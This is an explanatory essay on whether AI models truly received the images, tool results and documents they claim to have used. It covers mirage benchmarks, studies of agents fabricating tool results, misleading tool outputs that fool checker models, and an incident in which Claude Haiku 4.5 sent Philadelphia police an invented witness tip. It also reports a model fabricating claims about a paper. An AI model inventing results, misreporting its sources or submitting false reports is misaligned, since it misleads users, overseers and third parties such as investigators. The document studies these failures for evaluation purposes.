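Seven months before *MIRAGE*, OpenAI published a similar test in GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety testing. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often models responded deceptively. Its earlier model o3 did so 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

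OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations by removing important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The large drop suggests that a model can learn to notice when something is missing and say so, even if the question assumes it is there.

OpenAI's figure of 9 per cent is far below Asadi's average of more than 60 per cent for a group of models that included GPT-5, but the tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's test closely resembled the model's training, whereas Asadi's questions covered licence plates, paintings and much else. Answering a question about a chart often requires a particular value or label, and it may be easier to notice that the chart is missing than to invent a convincing number. OpenAI counted deceptive responses, while Asadi's judge counted every answer without a warning. Asadi and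 colleagues also included models with their reasoning turned down or off. Neither publication shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Later results suggest that the required answer format also matters. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, gives two rates for each model, one for prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer" and one for more lenient prompts.

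| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. A model told to write only an integer can't say that the chart is missing without breaking the instruction. This explains much of GPT-5.2's high rate but not all of it, because GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1 with lenient prompts. GPT-5.1's rate hardly depended on the format. A model can get worse at handling missing images while becoming more honest in general. In real conversations, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time, counting every kind of deception, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1.

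*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found a similar effect of format in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. An instruction to answer directly raised its rate of mirages on blank and wrong images from 45 to 90 per cent. After the researchers trained the model to decline, the same instruction raised the rate only from 14 to 16 per cent.

The same paper's experiment without images gives a rough idea of how newer models behave. Averaged over the five models and all the questions, about 61 per cent of responses were answers that didn't mention the missing image, 23 per cent were refusals, and 16 per cent were empty. GPT-5.5 produced most of the empty responses, returning nothing for 79 per cent of the questions. The researchers had limited most responses to 128 tokens, so GPT-5.5 may have used up its allowance on reasoning. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in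 normal use. The rate rose sharply between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the results for one version give little reason to trust the next.

### Sending the wrong picture

Researchers can test whether a model uses the images it receives by keeping the question the same and changing the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* asked each of 1,000 questions with four kinds of image: the right one, an all-black one, a wrong one of the same type (such as another chest X-ray), and one from a different field. A response to any of the last three counted as a mirage if it treated the image as the one the question was about.

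Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74 per cent of the black images, 38 per cent of the wrong images of the same type and 24 per cent of the unrelated ones. Training it to decline to answer in all three situations reduced these rates to 0.4, 24 and 3.5 per cent, averaged over four training runs. It also made the model decline more often when it had the right image, up from 3 to 15 per cent of the time.

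Wrong images of the same type remained a problem, probably because it is often unclear that they are wrong. If someone asks which bone is broken and the clinic has sent another patient's wrist X-ray, the image still fits the question and may even show a fracture. These cases were also difficult for the two human judges, who disagreed about 46 of the 140 responses to such images but only 13 of the 140 responses to black ones.

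In another experiment, the researchers trained the model with only the right images and black images. It then declined every time it received a black image but produced mirages for 92 per cent of the wrong images. If someone had tested this model only by removing or blacking out the image, the problem would have seemed completely fixed.

### Changing a picture against expectation

Removing or swapping a picture doesn't establish whether a model that has the right picture is reading it or relying on what such pictures usually show. If the model is asked how many legs a dog has in an ordinary photograph, it could correctly answer "four" either way. If someone edits in a fifth leg, a model that counts the legs in the photograph should answer "five", while one that relies on what it knows about dogs should still answer "four".

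A random code is even harder to guess. There are about 2.2 billion six-character codes made from the 26 letters and 10 digits, so a model that correctly reports the code in a photograph almost certainly read it there. But this shows only that the model can read characters. It could read every code correctly and still ignore a faint line on an X-ray.

It is harder to interpret a wrong answer about the dog. The model may have ignored the photograph, failed to make out the fifth leg, or noticed it and dismissed it as a mistake in the picture. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, tried to separate such explanations with a sequence of tests. In one example, an artificial picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

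1. The model receives an ordinary picture of the statue and must say, from common sense, whether it holds a torch or a sword. This checks that the model has the expectation in the first place.
2. It receives the altered picture and must say whether it contains the Statue of Liberty and whether it contains an umbrella.
3. It receives the altered picture with a sentence stating that the statue is holding a sword, and must answer according to the sentence. A model that still answers "torch" is reluctant to contradict common sense even in words.
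4. It receives the altered picture without the sentence and must say what the statue is holding.

In each test, the model must judge one true and one false statement correctly, so it can't pass by always saying "true". Only models that pass the first three tests for a picture go on to the fourth, and failing that one counts as relying on expectation instead of the picture. The benchmark covers 302 scenarios. The models tested are now out of date. Almost all of them relied heavily on expectation, with GPT-4o as the exception, and models built on larger language models did so less.

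The design is careful, but the second test checks only whether the model can recognise the statue, not the sword. A model that sees fine detail poorly might recognise the statue by its outline but be unable to make out what is in its hand. It would then fail the last test because it couldn't see the object, rather than for the reason the test is meant to detect. The last test also tells the model to forget common sense. Users rarely give that instruction, so passing shows that a model can use the picture when warned, but doesn't show that it normally does.

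A more recent result suggests that noticing a missing picture and reading a surprising one are separate skills. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training on HallusionBench, another benchmark that includes pictures altered against expectation. The training made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 56.2 per cent before and 56.7 per cent after. On a different benchmark, the same training cut mirages from 38 to 5 per cent.

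### How much an answer tells us about the picture

An accuracy score may not reveal whether a model uses the image or relies on what such images usually contain. Suppose 90 per cent of the X-rays in a test show a certain feature, and two models must report whether it is present. One always answers "yes". The other uses the X-ray and is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the feature is present and when it is absent. Both score 90 per cent.

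Mutual information separates them. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. For an answer A, a picture V and a question Q, it is:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when we know only the question, and the second is what remains when we also know the picture. If the picture makes no difference to the answer, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

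For the two models, A is the model's answer, and all that matters about the picture is whether it shows the feature. The model that always says "yes" conveys no information, because its answer is never uncertain. The other model says "yes" to 82 per cent of the X-rays, which gives an entropy of 0.68 bits. Once we know whether the feature is present, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its answer conveys the difference, 0.21 bits.

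If we change the test so that half the X-rays show the feature, the difference also appears in the scores. The second model now says "yes" half the time, so its answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the same 0.47 bits leaves a score of 0.53 bits.

| Share of X-rays with the feature | Measure | Always says "yes" | Right 90% of the time in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
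| 90% | Information | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 50% | Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | Information | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The second model reads X-rays equally well in both tests. It conveys less information in the first because anyone could have guessed that the feature was there.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses the same formula with A as the correct answer, so the result describes the questions rather than a model. It proves that this quantity is exactly how much a model's training loss increases if it ignores the pictures but otherwise predicts answers as well as possible. If a perfectly visible feature is in half the pictures, ignoring them adds 1 bit of loss per question. If it is in 99 per cent, ignoring them adds only 0.08 bits. Training on questions that nearly always have the same answer therefore does little to make a model use the pictures.

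Conditioning on the question matters because the question can contain information about the image. The text-only model that beat the radiologists gave answers that were strongly correlated with the X-rays, because whoever or whatever wrote the questions had information about them. But the model would have given the same answer to the same question if the X-ray had been different, so the mutual information between X-ray and answer, given the question, is zero. Holding the question fixed also removes the correlation between the woman's fracture and her account of her fall. Mutual information given the question is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the dependence that Lewis's condition requires, provided that the researchers choose the pictures themselves.

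The measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that said "no" whenever the feature was present and "yes" whenever it was absent would score zero for accuracy but convey a full bit in the balanced test, because it would be seeing the feature and mislabelling it. If we measure information about the whole picture instead of one feature, a model that answered "yes" to bright X-rays and "no" to dark ones could also convey a full bit, even though that information might have nothing to do with the bone.

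For this reason, it is best to calculate information only about the feature being reported, which is easy for yes-or-no questions and difficult for free descriptions. Estimates from small tests also tend to be too high. A model that tossed a coin for each of 50 X-rays would appear, on average, to convey about 0.014 bits, because chance would rarely spread its answers perfectly evenly.

Even a high figure for the right feature can mislead, because the model may be inferring that feature from another one. If most of the broken wrists in a test were X-rayed in plaster, a model could convey a lot of information about fractures by looking for the plaster. To test for this, researchers could add plaster to the X-ray of an unbroken wrist and check whether the model reports a break.

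## Testing reports about documents, tools and sensors against the log

When an agent writes "I checked the sensor, and the water is at 3.4 metres", someone can compare the sentence with a log. The log alone can be enough to show that a report about a tool is false, whereas testing a report about an image often takes an experiment.

The agent's sentence may be unwarranted for several reasons, even if the water really is at 3.4 metres:

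| What the records show | What is wrong with the report |
|---|---|
| No request to the sensor ran | The agent checked nothing |
| The request ran and returned "[REDACTED]" | The agent checked but got no reading |
| The tool returned "Current level: 3.4 m" after looking up an old value | The agent repeated the tool's overstatement |
| Another model's summary of the readings arrived | The agent read about the sensor data but didn't receive it |
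| The reading arrived from a different sensor | The level is right but the source is wrong |

### Answers written before the tool runs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, searched the records of 13 models for results that no tool had returned. The models could use simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. An answer counted as fabricated if the model reported a tool result, or claimed to have done something with a tool, when it had received nothing from one. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. All of these models are now out of date.

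The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's rule missed about a third of the cases that a separate judge model flagged. The rates also come from runs in which the software was meant to change one detail of the agent's first request, such as the city. That can't explain the fabrications, because they involved requests that never ran, so the software had nothing to change.

Most of them arose from the format. The agents used ReAct, a common scheme in which a model cycles through reasoning, requesting tools and reading the results. The model should write a line that begins "Action:" and wait while the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. Once the context contains enough to answer, the model writes "Final Answer:" and the session ends.

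However, Gurram's software did not make the model stop after writing an action. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Mumbai, the model might write a request for the weather there and then immediately write a final answer of 31 degrees. The software checks for a final answer first and ends the session when it finds one, so the weather tool never runs. Among the commercial models, 469 runs had no tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written an action and a final answer together.

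A model trained on records of successful tool runs can presumably supply a plausible result itself.

Gurram attributes the fabrications to both the model and the software. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of runs under this scheme, but in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for tool requests. The software could also force the model to stop after each request, or reject a final answer if the request before it hasn't run. A developer who does neither is partly to blame for the fabrications.

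But GPT-4o used the same software and fabricated no results in 50 runs. When a model writes "31 degrees", its context window contains its request but no result, which shows that it has no reading. Similarly, if a laboratory form has boxes for "measurement to take" and "result" side by side, and a technician fills in both before taking the measurement, the laboratory should redesign the form, but the technician has still made up a result. Stopping the model after its request keeps the invented temperature from the user but doesn't make the model less inclined to invent one.

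People who read only the answers can easily miss this. Three annotators marked 100 answers right or wrong by comparing them with descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and they agreed closely with one another. Gurram then scored 85 of the same runs with a program that checks which tools ran, what details they received, and whether the values in the answer match the correct results. The program's score differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18 runs. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result.

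Cruder scoring can hide much of the problem. On 306 runs with unaltered requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 per cent by word matching, because its answers mentioned the right city or event, but 5.6 per cent by the program that checked the records.

### Results that contain no answer

An agent can also run the right tool and get nothing useful back. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional bank accounts, flights, medical results, sensors and other systems, which could be answered only by using a tool. The software forced the model to call the tool and then always returned something unusable. For two types of failure, the result included "status: error". For the other six, it included "status: ok", although the value was missing, unreadable, out of date or hidden.

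The main results cover one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose. A larger Gemini model labelled an answer "dishonest" if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not stating one, such as "I am not able to access account balances". When Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to base its answer on what the tool returned, 14.1 per cent of answers were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

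| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the relevant field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
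| A timeout | error | 0% |

The model reliably reported tool failures that were explicit in the tool's output, but it often missed failures it had to infer.

The figure for redacted values is hard to interpret. Sethi and colleagues count it as a fabrication when the model invents a balance of $4,182.30 and when it repeats the placeholder, writing "The current balance is [REDACTED]". The second answer is useless, but the user can see that it contains no balance. They also count treating missing data as zero or "none", which could be much more harmful. For example, an agent might take an empty allergy record to mean that a patient has no allergies. The word "dishonest" suggests an intention to mislead, which the test doesn't measure.

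Without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.2 per cent of answers were still dishonest, so the instruction wasn't the main cause. In a slightly different test, 24.7 per cent of answers were dishonest under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues examined the instructions of nine such frameworks and found that none specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

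They then added an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. This cut dishonest answers from 97 of the 688 to six, or 0.87 per cent. Two other instructions told the model to check the result but didn't give it a set way to report failure, and the rates of dishonest answers were 4.5 and 6.5 per cent. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a recognised way to report failure. This fits OpenAI's results with missing charts, where GPT-5.2 did much worse when the only permitted answer was an integer.

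The experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation, though. The successful instruction also listed signs of failure that closely match the failures in the test, including nulls, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, so the list may account for part of the improvement. Because every result in the benchmark was unusable, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would also have got a perfect score. A better test would mix in good results and count how often the model rejects them.

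The status line is also useful because ordinary software can read it. When the model declared a failure, more than 99 per cent of its answers were honest. When it left out the line, 46 to 49 per cent contained fabrications, so a developer could hold back any answer without a status line.

Sethi and colleagues also suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. Software can easily do this for an empty value or the word "[REDACTED]", but not for an old sensor reading with no timestamp.

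### Results that overstate what the tool did

Sometimes a tool works correctly but describes its results misleadingly. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When the assistant looked for documents from 1920, its search tool fetched the first 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772 from that year. The assistant had no access to the database or the tool's code, so it had no way of knowing there were more.

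Jeffries's grading rules would still have allowed the agent to write "The search returned 20 documents", which describes its input. They don't allow "The archive contains 20 documents from 1920", because the agent has received only a small part of the archive.

The system had three similar faults. One tool reported searching a document's full text when it had searched only part of it. Another version presented estimated page numbers as exact, an error a reviewer caught before release. The tools also returned ID numbers without indicating whether they referred to documents or single-page scans.

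Jeffries tested all four faults by giving agents the same tool results in two wordings, a misleading one and one that supplied the missing information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions about 32 results, five times with each wording. The table gives the share of answers, out of 120 in each case, that contained an unsupported claim.

| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Clearer wording |
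|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system a number belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Developers sometimes use a second model to check an agent's answers against the tool output. Jeffries tested this by writing false answers and showing each answer to three such checkers with both wordings. For the first three faults, the checkers accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts with the misleading wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clearer wording.

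The checkers did the task they were given, which was to decide whether the tool output supported the answer, and the misleading output did support it. In another test, Jeffries gave them 46 false answers that agents had actually written. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted these answers.

| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
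| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A checker that receives only what the agent received offers little protection against a misleading tool. The two may agree only because they were given the same error, just as two microscopes may show the same fault in a damaged specimen.

Clearer wording hardly helped with identification numbers. In these cases, the user asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool had returned only a document number. With the clearer wording, only seven of the 120 answers correctly stated that no scan number was available. Most of the others gave the document number, although the output now labelled it "doc".

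With the other faults, the clearer wording gave the agent a better figure or a warning to pass on. Here the agent had to reject an assumption in the question, which may be why it did so badly. Models often fail to do this when someone asks about an X-ray that never arrived. The mistake is also hard to notice afterwards, because all but two of the document numbers also open an unrelated scan. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the distinction, for instance by refusing a document number where it needs a scan number.

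The rates don't measure how common such faults are, because Jeffries chose cases in which he knew the wording was misleading. The agents also received a single result and couldn't search again. The clearer wording added instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, along with facts, so it is uncertain how much the facts alone would have helped.

### Excerpts, summaries and shortened conversations

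An agent often receives only part of a document. A search tool may return a few passages, another model may summarize the document for the agent, or the software may replace the early messages of a long conversation with a summary. In each case, the agent may still write "I have read the contract".

The archive that Jeffries studied contains an example of the first problem. Its document search tool checked at most the first million characters of each text, but reported "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In one transcript of 1,031,201 characters, a search term first appeared at position 1,000,072. An agent that relied on the tool's report would tell the user that the term wasn't there.

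An excerpt can support some claims better than others. If a passage of a lease sets the rent at £900 a month, the agent has good reason to report that figure, although another clause might change it. The same passage gives weaker support for the claim that the lease has no break clause, because one could appear on a page the agent hasn't read.

Suppose such leases are 60 pages long and half of them have a break clause, which is equally likely to be on any page. If the agent receives three random pages and finds no break clause, the chance that the lease has one falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. If the pages came from a search tool that finds 80 per cent of break clauses, the chance falls to 17 per cent. The same three pages can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, and the agent can't tell which unless it knows how the tool chose them.

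Models seem to be better at noticing a gap when it is visible. In Sethi and colleagues' test, only 3.5 per cent of answers were dishonest when the reply broke off before the value. Every answer overclaimed in Jeffries's test when the tool hid that it had stopped searching. The tests used different models and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason for software to mark what it cuts.

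Popular agents don't always do this. Jeffries found that Hermes, whose file reader can silently drop scanned pages, also cuts matching lines in its search results to 500 characters without marking the cut. A tool in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, searched only recent history but reported older messages as not found. One of OpenClaw's maintainers has since accepted a fix.

A summary by another model raises the same difficulty as a machine-written caption. Suppose one agent sends another this summary of a lease: "Standard lease, no unusual terms." The second agent tells the user, "I have reviewed the lease, and it contains no unusual terms." Its log shows that it received only the five-word summary. Someone would have to check the first agent's log to find out whether either agent had read the lease. Even if the first agent had received every page, it judged which terms were unusual,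 and the second agent could not check that judgement.

A model's claim to have read a document may have been well founded before software shortened the conversation. Suppose a user pastes a lease into a chat on Monday and the model answers questions about it. By Friday, the software has replaced Monday's messages with the sentence "The user shared a lease, and the assistant reviewed it." The user now asks whether the lease allows pets. "I have read your lease" is still true in a sense, but the lease is no longer in the context window, and the model may fill the gap with a typical clause about pets.

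To test Friday's answer, someone has to look at what the model received when it wrote that answer. A log of the whole conversation would show the lease arriving on Monday, which could make the answer seem well founded, but the log can show only that the lease had once been available.

### Right answers with the wrong source

Even when a model receives a whole document, it may attribute its answer to the wrong part. Researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built the CiteVQA benchmark to measure this, with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, a model must answer each question and identify the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer.

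GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone, but 59 when the source also had to be right. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on this combined measure. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 22.5 and found the right page less than 58 per cent of the time.

If a model writes "I found this in Table 4" and the number is in Table 7, its report is false, but the error doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have guessed from general knowledge, or it may have used Table 7 and cited the wrong table. Changing the number in Table 7 would help distinguish these cases, because a model that used the table should then give a different answer.

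Some of the errors may also come from the benchmark. A long report often states the same figure twice, once in a table and once in the text, and a model could cite the place the benchmark doesn't list. The researchers tested which sources were necessary, but according to The Decoder they removed whole documents, which wouldn't detect repetition within one document. They also used models such as Gemini 3 Flash to trace the evidence. This could give other Gemini models an advantage if they tend to choose the same passages.

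Finding the right place seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Models scored higher when given only the relevant pages or the right document, and the small model Qwen3-VL-8B gained more than 13 points.

### A false witness in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). One page described the murder and had a form for tips from the public.

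The model wrote that it might have information about the case. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's next sentence, which begins "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and places this person near the street named on the page. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

No tool had failed, since the model had received the page and its form went through. But the model claimed to have seen a person in a street, which nothing in its input could support. It also invented a second detail. According to Mixnews' *Нейросеть Claude отправила полиции выдуманную информацию об убийстве* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report, the page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match. The model had apparently written what such tips usually contain.

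Anthropic told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid it from submitting forms. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile account of the incident, reports Anthropic's view that the model was generating example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

That may be right, and it resembles the defence that a model describes a missing X-ray because it takes the request to be for a sample report. But the defence matters much less to the people who receive the report. Someone who asks a chatbot to interpret an X-ray might want a sample. The police had asked for information about a murder, and nothing in the form indicated that the sighting was an example, so they had good reason to read the model's sentence as a witness's claim, whatever the model was doing.

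The case also shows that a log only helps if someone reads it. According to The Pulse of NH, Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police on 7 October.

### Delivery and use

A complete log can prove whether a particular text reached the model. Full records of each step survived for about 21,000 of the runs that Gurram rescored. For the other 12,673, only the final answer and the number of steps survived, so nobody can now check what the models received in those runs.

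The text that reached the model also can't show what the tool left out, as the 20 documents from 1920 illustrate. Signing the tool's results doesn't solve this. Jeffries mentions a system that checks agents' claims against signed records of tool results. Its developer concedes that a record stays valid even if the data behind it is wrong.

A log also cannot prove that an agent used an input it received. Suppose a water-level sensor returns 3.4 metres and the agent answers "3.4 metres". The agent might have taken that figure from a tide table already in its context window. A match is better evidence when the value is hard to guess. If the sensor returned 3.417 metres and the agent repeated all four digits, it probably used the reading.

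Changing the result is a more direct test. Gurram ran such an experiment, though to measure how errors spread. After the model had written its first request, the software replaced one detail with a wrong one, for example changing London to Manchester. In one group of runs, where the altered request went through without any errors, the agents gave wrong answers to 186 (67 per cent) of the 277 questions they had answered correctly without the alteration.

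This is a problem for anyone who relies on such agents, since they rarely noticed that the result was about the wrong thing and asked again. But it is also good evidence that many of the original answers depended on what the tool had returned. Gurram's full logs recorded both the request that the model wrote and the one that the software ran. A log of only the model's request would show a question about London and a result, but not why the result was about another city.

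Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of the 175 altered runs, so there was almost nothing to corrupt, and the alteration raised its error rate only from 94.9 to 95.4 per cent. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis had counted this as rejecting bad input, but a model can also appear robust because it rarely uses its tools.

Automatically checking answers against a log can block correct answers and miss invented results. Gurram tried withholding any answer that contained a number found in no tool result. For GPT-4o mini, this check withheld 62 answers. In a matching set of runs without the check, the model got 24 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 56 per cent of all the questions, though the scoring was crude. The check was therefore mostly stopping the model from answering questions it could get right, partly because it counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported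 values. It also can't detect an invented result when no tool has run, because there is nothing to compare the result with, so those cases would need a separate rule.

### A source record for each claim

Sánchez (2026) proposes in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that every claim in an agent's answer should have a "receipt", a record that traces it to the specific evidence that supports it. A receipt must let someone else check that support against an unchanged copy of the source, whereas an ordinary citation is only the model's assertion that the source supports its claim.

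One reason to record each claim, and not just each answer, is that true and invented claims can appear together. While helping Sánchez prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three unsupported claims about the study. For example, it said that the paper didn't test questions that need a long chain of look-ups, when it did. After Sánchez challenged it, the model acknowledged that the tables were real and that it had fabricated the claims.

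A log of that session could have shown that the result files reached the model, which might have led a reader to trust the explanations as well as the tables. Requiring a separate receipt for each claim should have exposed the invented explanations. But this is a single case, and Sánchez hasn't tested whether receipts make agents more accurate or help people catch more errors.

The paper's main experiment illustrates why it is hard to tell from a final answer what went wrong. Six leading models answered 41 questions about a set of financial documents, first with only the relevant documents and then with the whole set. Accuracy fell for all six, by 4 to 18 percentage points, but after Sánchez removed two faulty questions, only two of the drops were clearly larger than chance would explain.

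An answer can be marked wrong for several reasons. The agent might not have found the right document, or might have found it without the relevant passage reaching its context window. It might have misread the passage. Or the scoring program might have rejected a correct answer, as it did when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A log can show whether the passage reached the context window, which separates the first two reasons from the others.

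A receipt shows that a source supports a claim, but not that the model got the claim from that source. The model could have answered from memory and then searched for a suitable passage. Someone who only wants to know the rent on a flat could still use the receipt to check the figure, but the model's report that "I read this in the lease" would be false. The order of events in the log can help detect this, since a passage that entered the context window after the model wrote its answer can't have been the basis for it.

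Claims that something is absent are harder to document. A lease doesn't state that it has no break clause, so documenting that claim would require a list of every page the agent received. The reader would then depend on the software that produced the list, and the list would be false if the software reported "Searched the FULL text" after stopping at a million characters.

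## Whether a model can tell what it received from what it made up

In English, someone who says "I can see a break in the radius" could leave out how she knows and just say "The radius is broken". Speakers of some other languages have less choice. In Tariana, a language of north-west Brazil, a verb normally needs an ending that indicates how the speaker knows. Linguists call such markers evidentials. Alexandra Aikhenvald, a linguist who has described the language, gives the example of a sentence about a man named José playing football. It can take any of five endings, depending on whether the speaker:

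- saw him play;
- heard the game without seeing it;
- infers it from something she can see, such as his missing football boots;
- assumes it, because he usually plays at that time;
- heard about it from someone else.

An answer in Tariana from the chatbot that never received the woman's X-ray should have the ending for an assumption, and one from a model that relied on the radiologist's letter should have the ending for hearsay. Neither should have the ending for things the speaker saw.

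Languages classify sources of information differently. Turkish has one past-tense ending, *-miş*, for both what a speaker has inferred and what others have told her, much as Dignāga treated testimony as a kind of inference. Tariana separates the two, as the Nyāya school did.

Even when grammar requires speakers to name the source of their information, they can name the wrong one. To choose the right ending, they have to know where the information came from. Psychologists call this ability source monitoring, and people are often bad at it.

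### Remembering what never happened

In "Reality Monitoring" (1981), the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell whether they perceived something they remember or only imagined it. They argued that people have to work this out from what the memory is like. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake a vivid image that came easily for something they saw. In an earlier experiment by Johnson, Raye and colleagues, the more often participants had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it.

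A question can also add something to a memory. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast when they "hit" each other. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group and seven in the "hit" group said they had. The woman's question about her wrist could have a similar effect on a model, because it assumes there is a fracture.

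But a model can check more easily than the students, who could not watch the film again, because its context window still contains whatever it received. If the window contains no visual tokens, no picture arrived. The window also normally contains markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The model could use these to work out that the fracture first appeared in its own answer, unless software has since replaced the conversation with a summary.

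A detailed description is also weak evidence that a model received a picture. Models have invented a complete licence plate for a photograph that nobody sent.

### When "I saw it" is warranted

For a model to be warranted in saying that it saw a particular feature of a picture, at least three things should be true:

1. The picture was in the model's context window when it wrote the answer.
2. What the model wrote about the feature depended on the picture.
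3. The model would not have claimed to see the feature if the picture had failed to arrive.

People who doubt that models can see at all will want to add another condition or replace "I saw" with something like "The image shows". The three conditions apply to that wording too.

The last condition concerns source monitoring. Suppose two models receive the woman's X-ray and both read the break correctly. If the upload had failed, the first would have said it had no picture, while the second would have written "I can see" anyway. Both used the picture, but only the first model's words give the woman a reason to think it received one.

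How the other model would have behaved in different circumstances bears on whether people should accept its word, even if it doesn't bear on whether the model sees. Lewis thought that someone whose prosthetic eye works only once still sees on that occasion. But Sellars required a speaker to know that her report is a reliable symptom of what it reports, and this model's "I can see" isn't a reliable symptom of a picture. Sellars's condition should cover only ordinary failures, such as a lost attachment. Otherwise even a careful human witness would fail it, since a skilled enough hypnotist could make her claim to have seen almost anything.

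A model that says "I can see" when it was given no picture may be lying, meaning that it registered there was no picture and wrote the words to make the user believe there was one. It may instead be confusing its sources, treating a picture it made up as one it received. Or it may be repeating a phrase it learned in training. Answers about X-rays often begin with "I can see", so the model may write it without registering anything about the source.

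A follow-up question can help distinguish these cases. If someone asks "Did you receive an image?", a model that has confused its sources should say yes and keep relying on the picture, perhaps by estimating the angle of the break. A model that used a stock phrase may immediately say no, but so may a model that lied and has been challenged. To detect a lie, researchers would also have to check whether the false claims become more common when the model has something to gain from them. Requiring the model to state first whether it received an image, as the retrieval-status line does for tools, might help with stock phrases, because the model then has to address the source explicitly.

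Saying that a model has confused its sources may assume an ability it doesn't have. The students in the crash experiment could normally tell what they had seen from what someone had told them, but on this occasion they got it wrong. A model that doesn't track where its information came from can't confuse its sources in that sense. To find out whether models do track this, researchers have looked at what happens inside them.

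### Looking for mirages in a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether activations show that a model is answering as if it had no picture, even when it has one. Their main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

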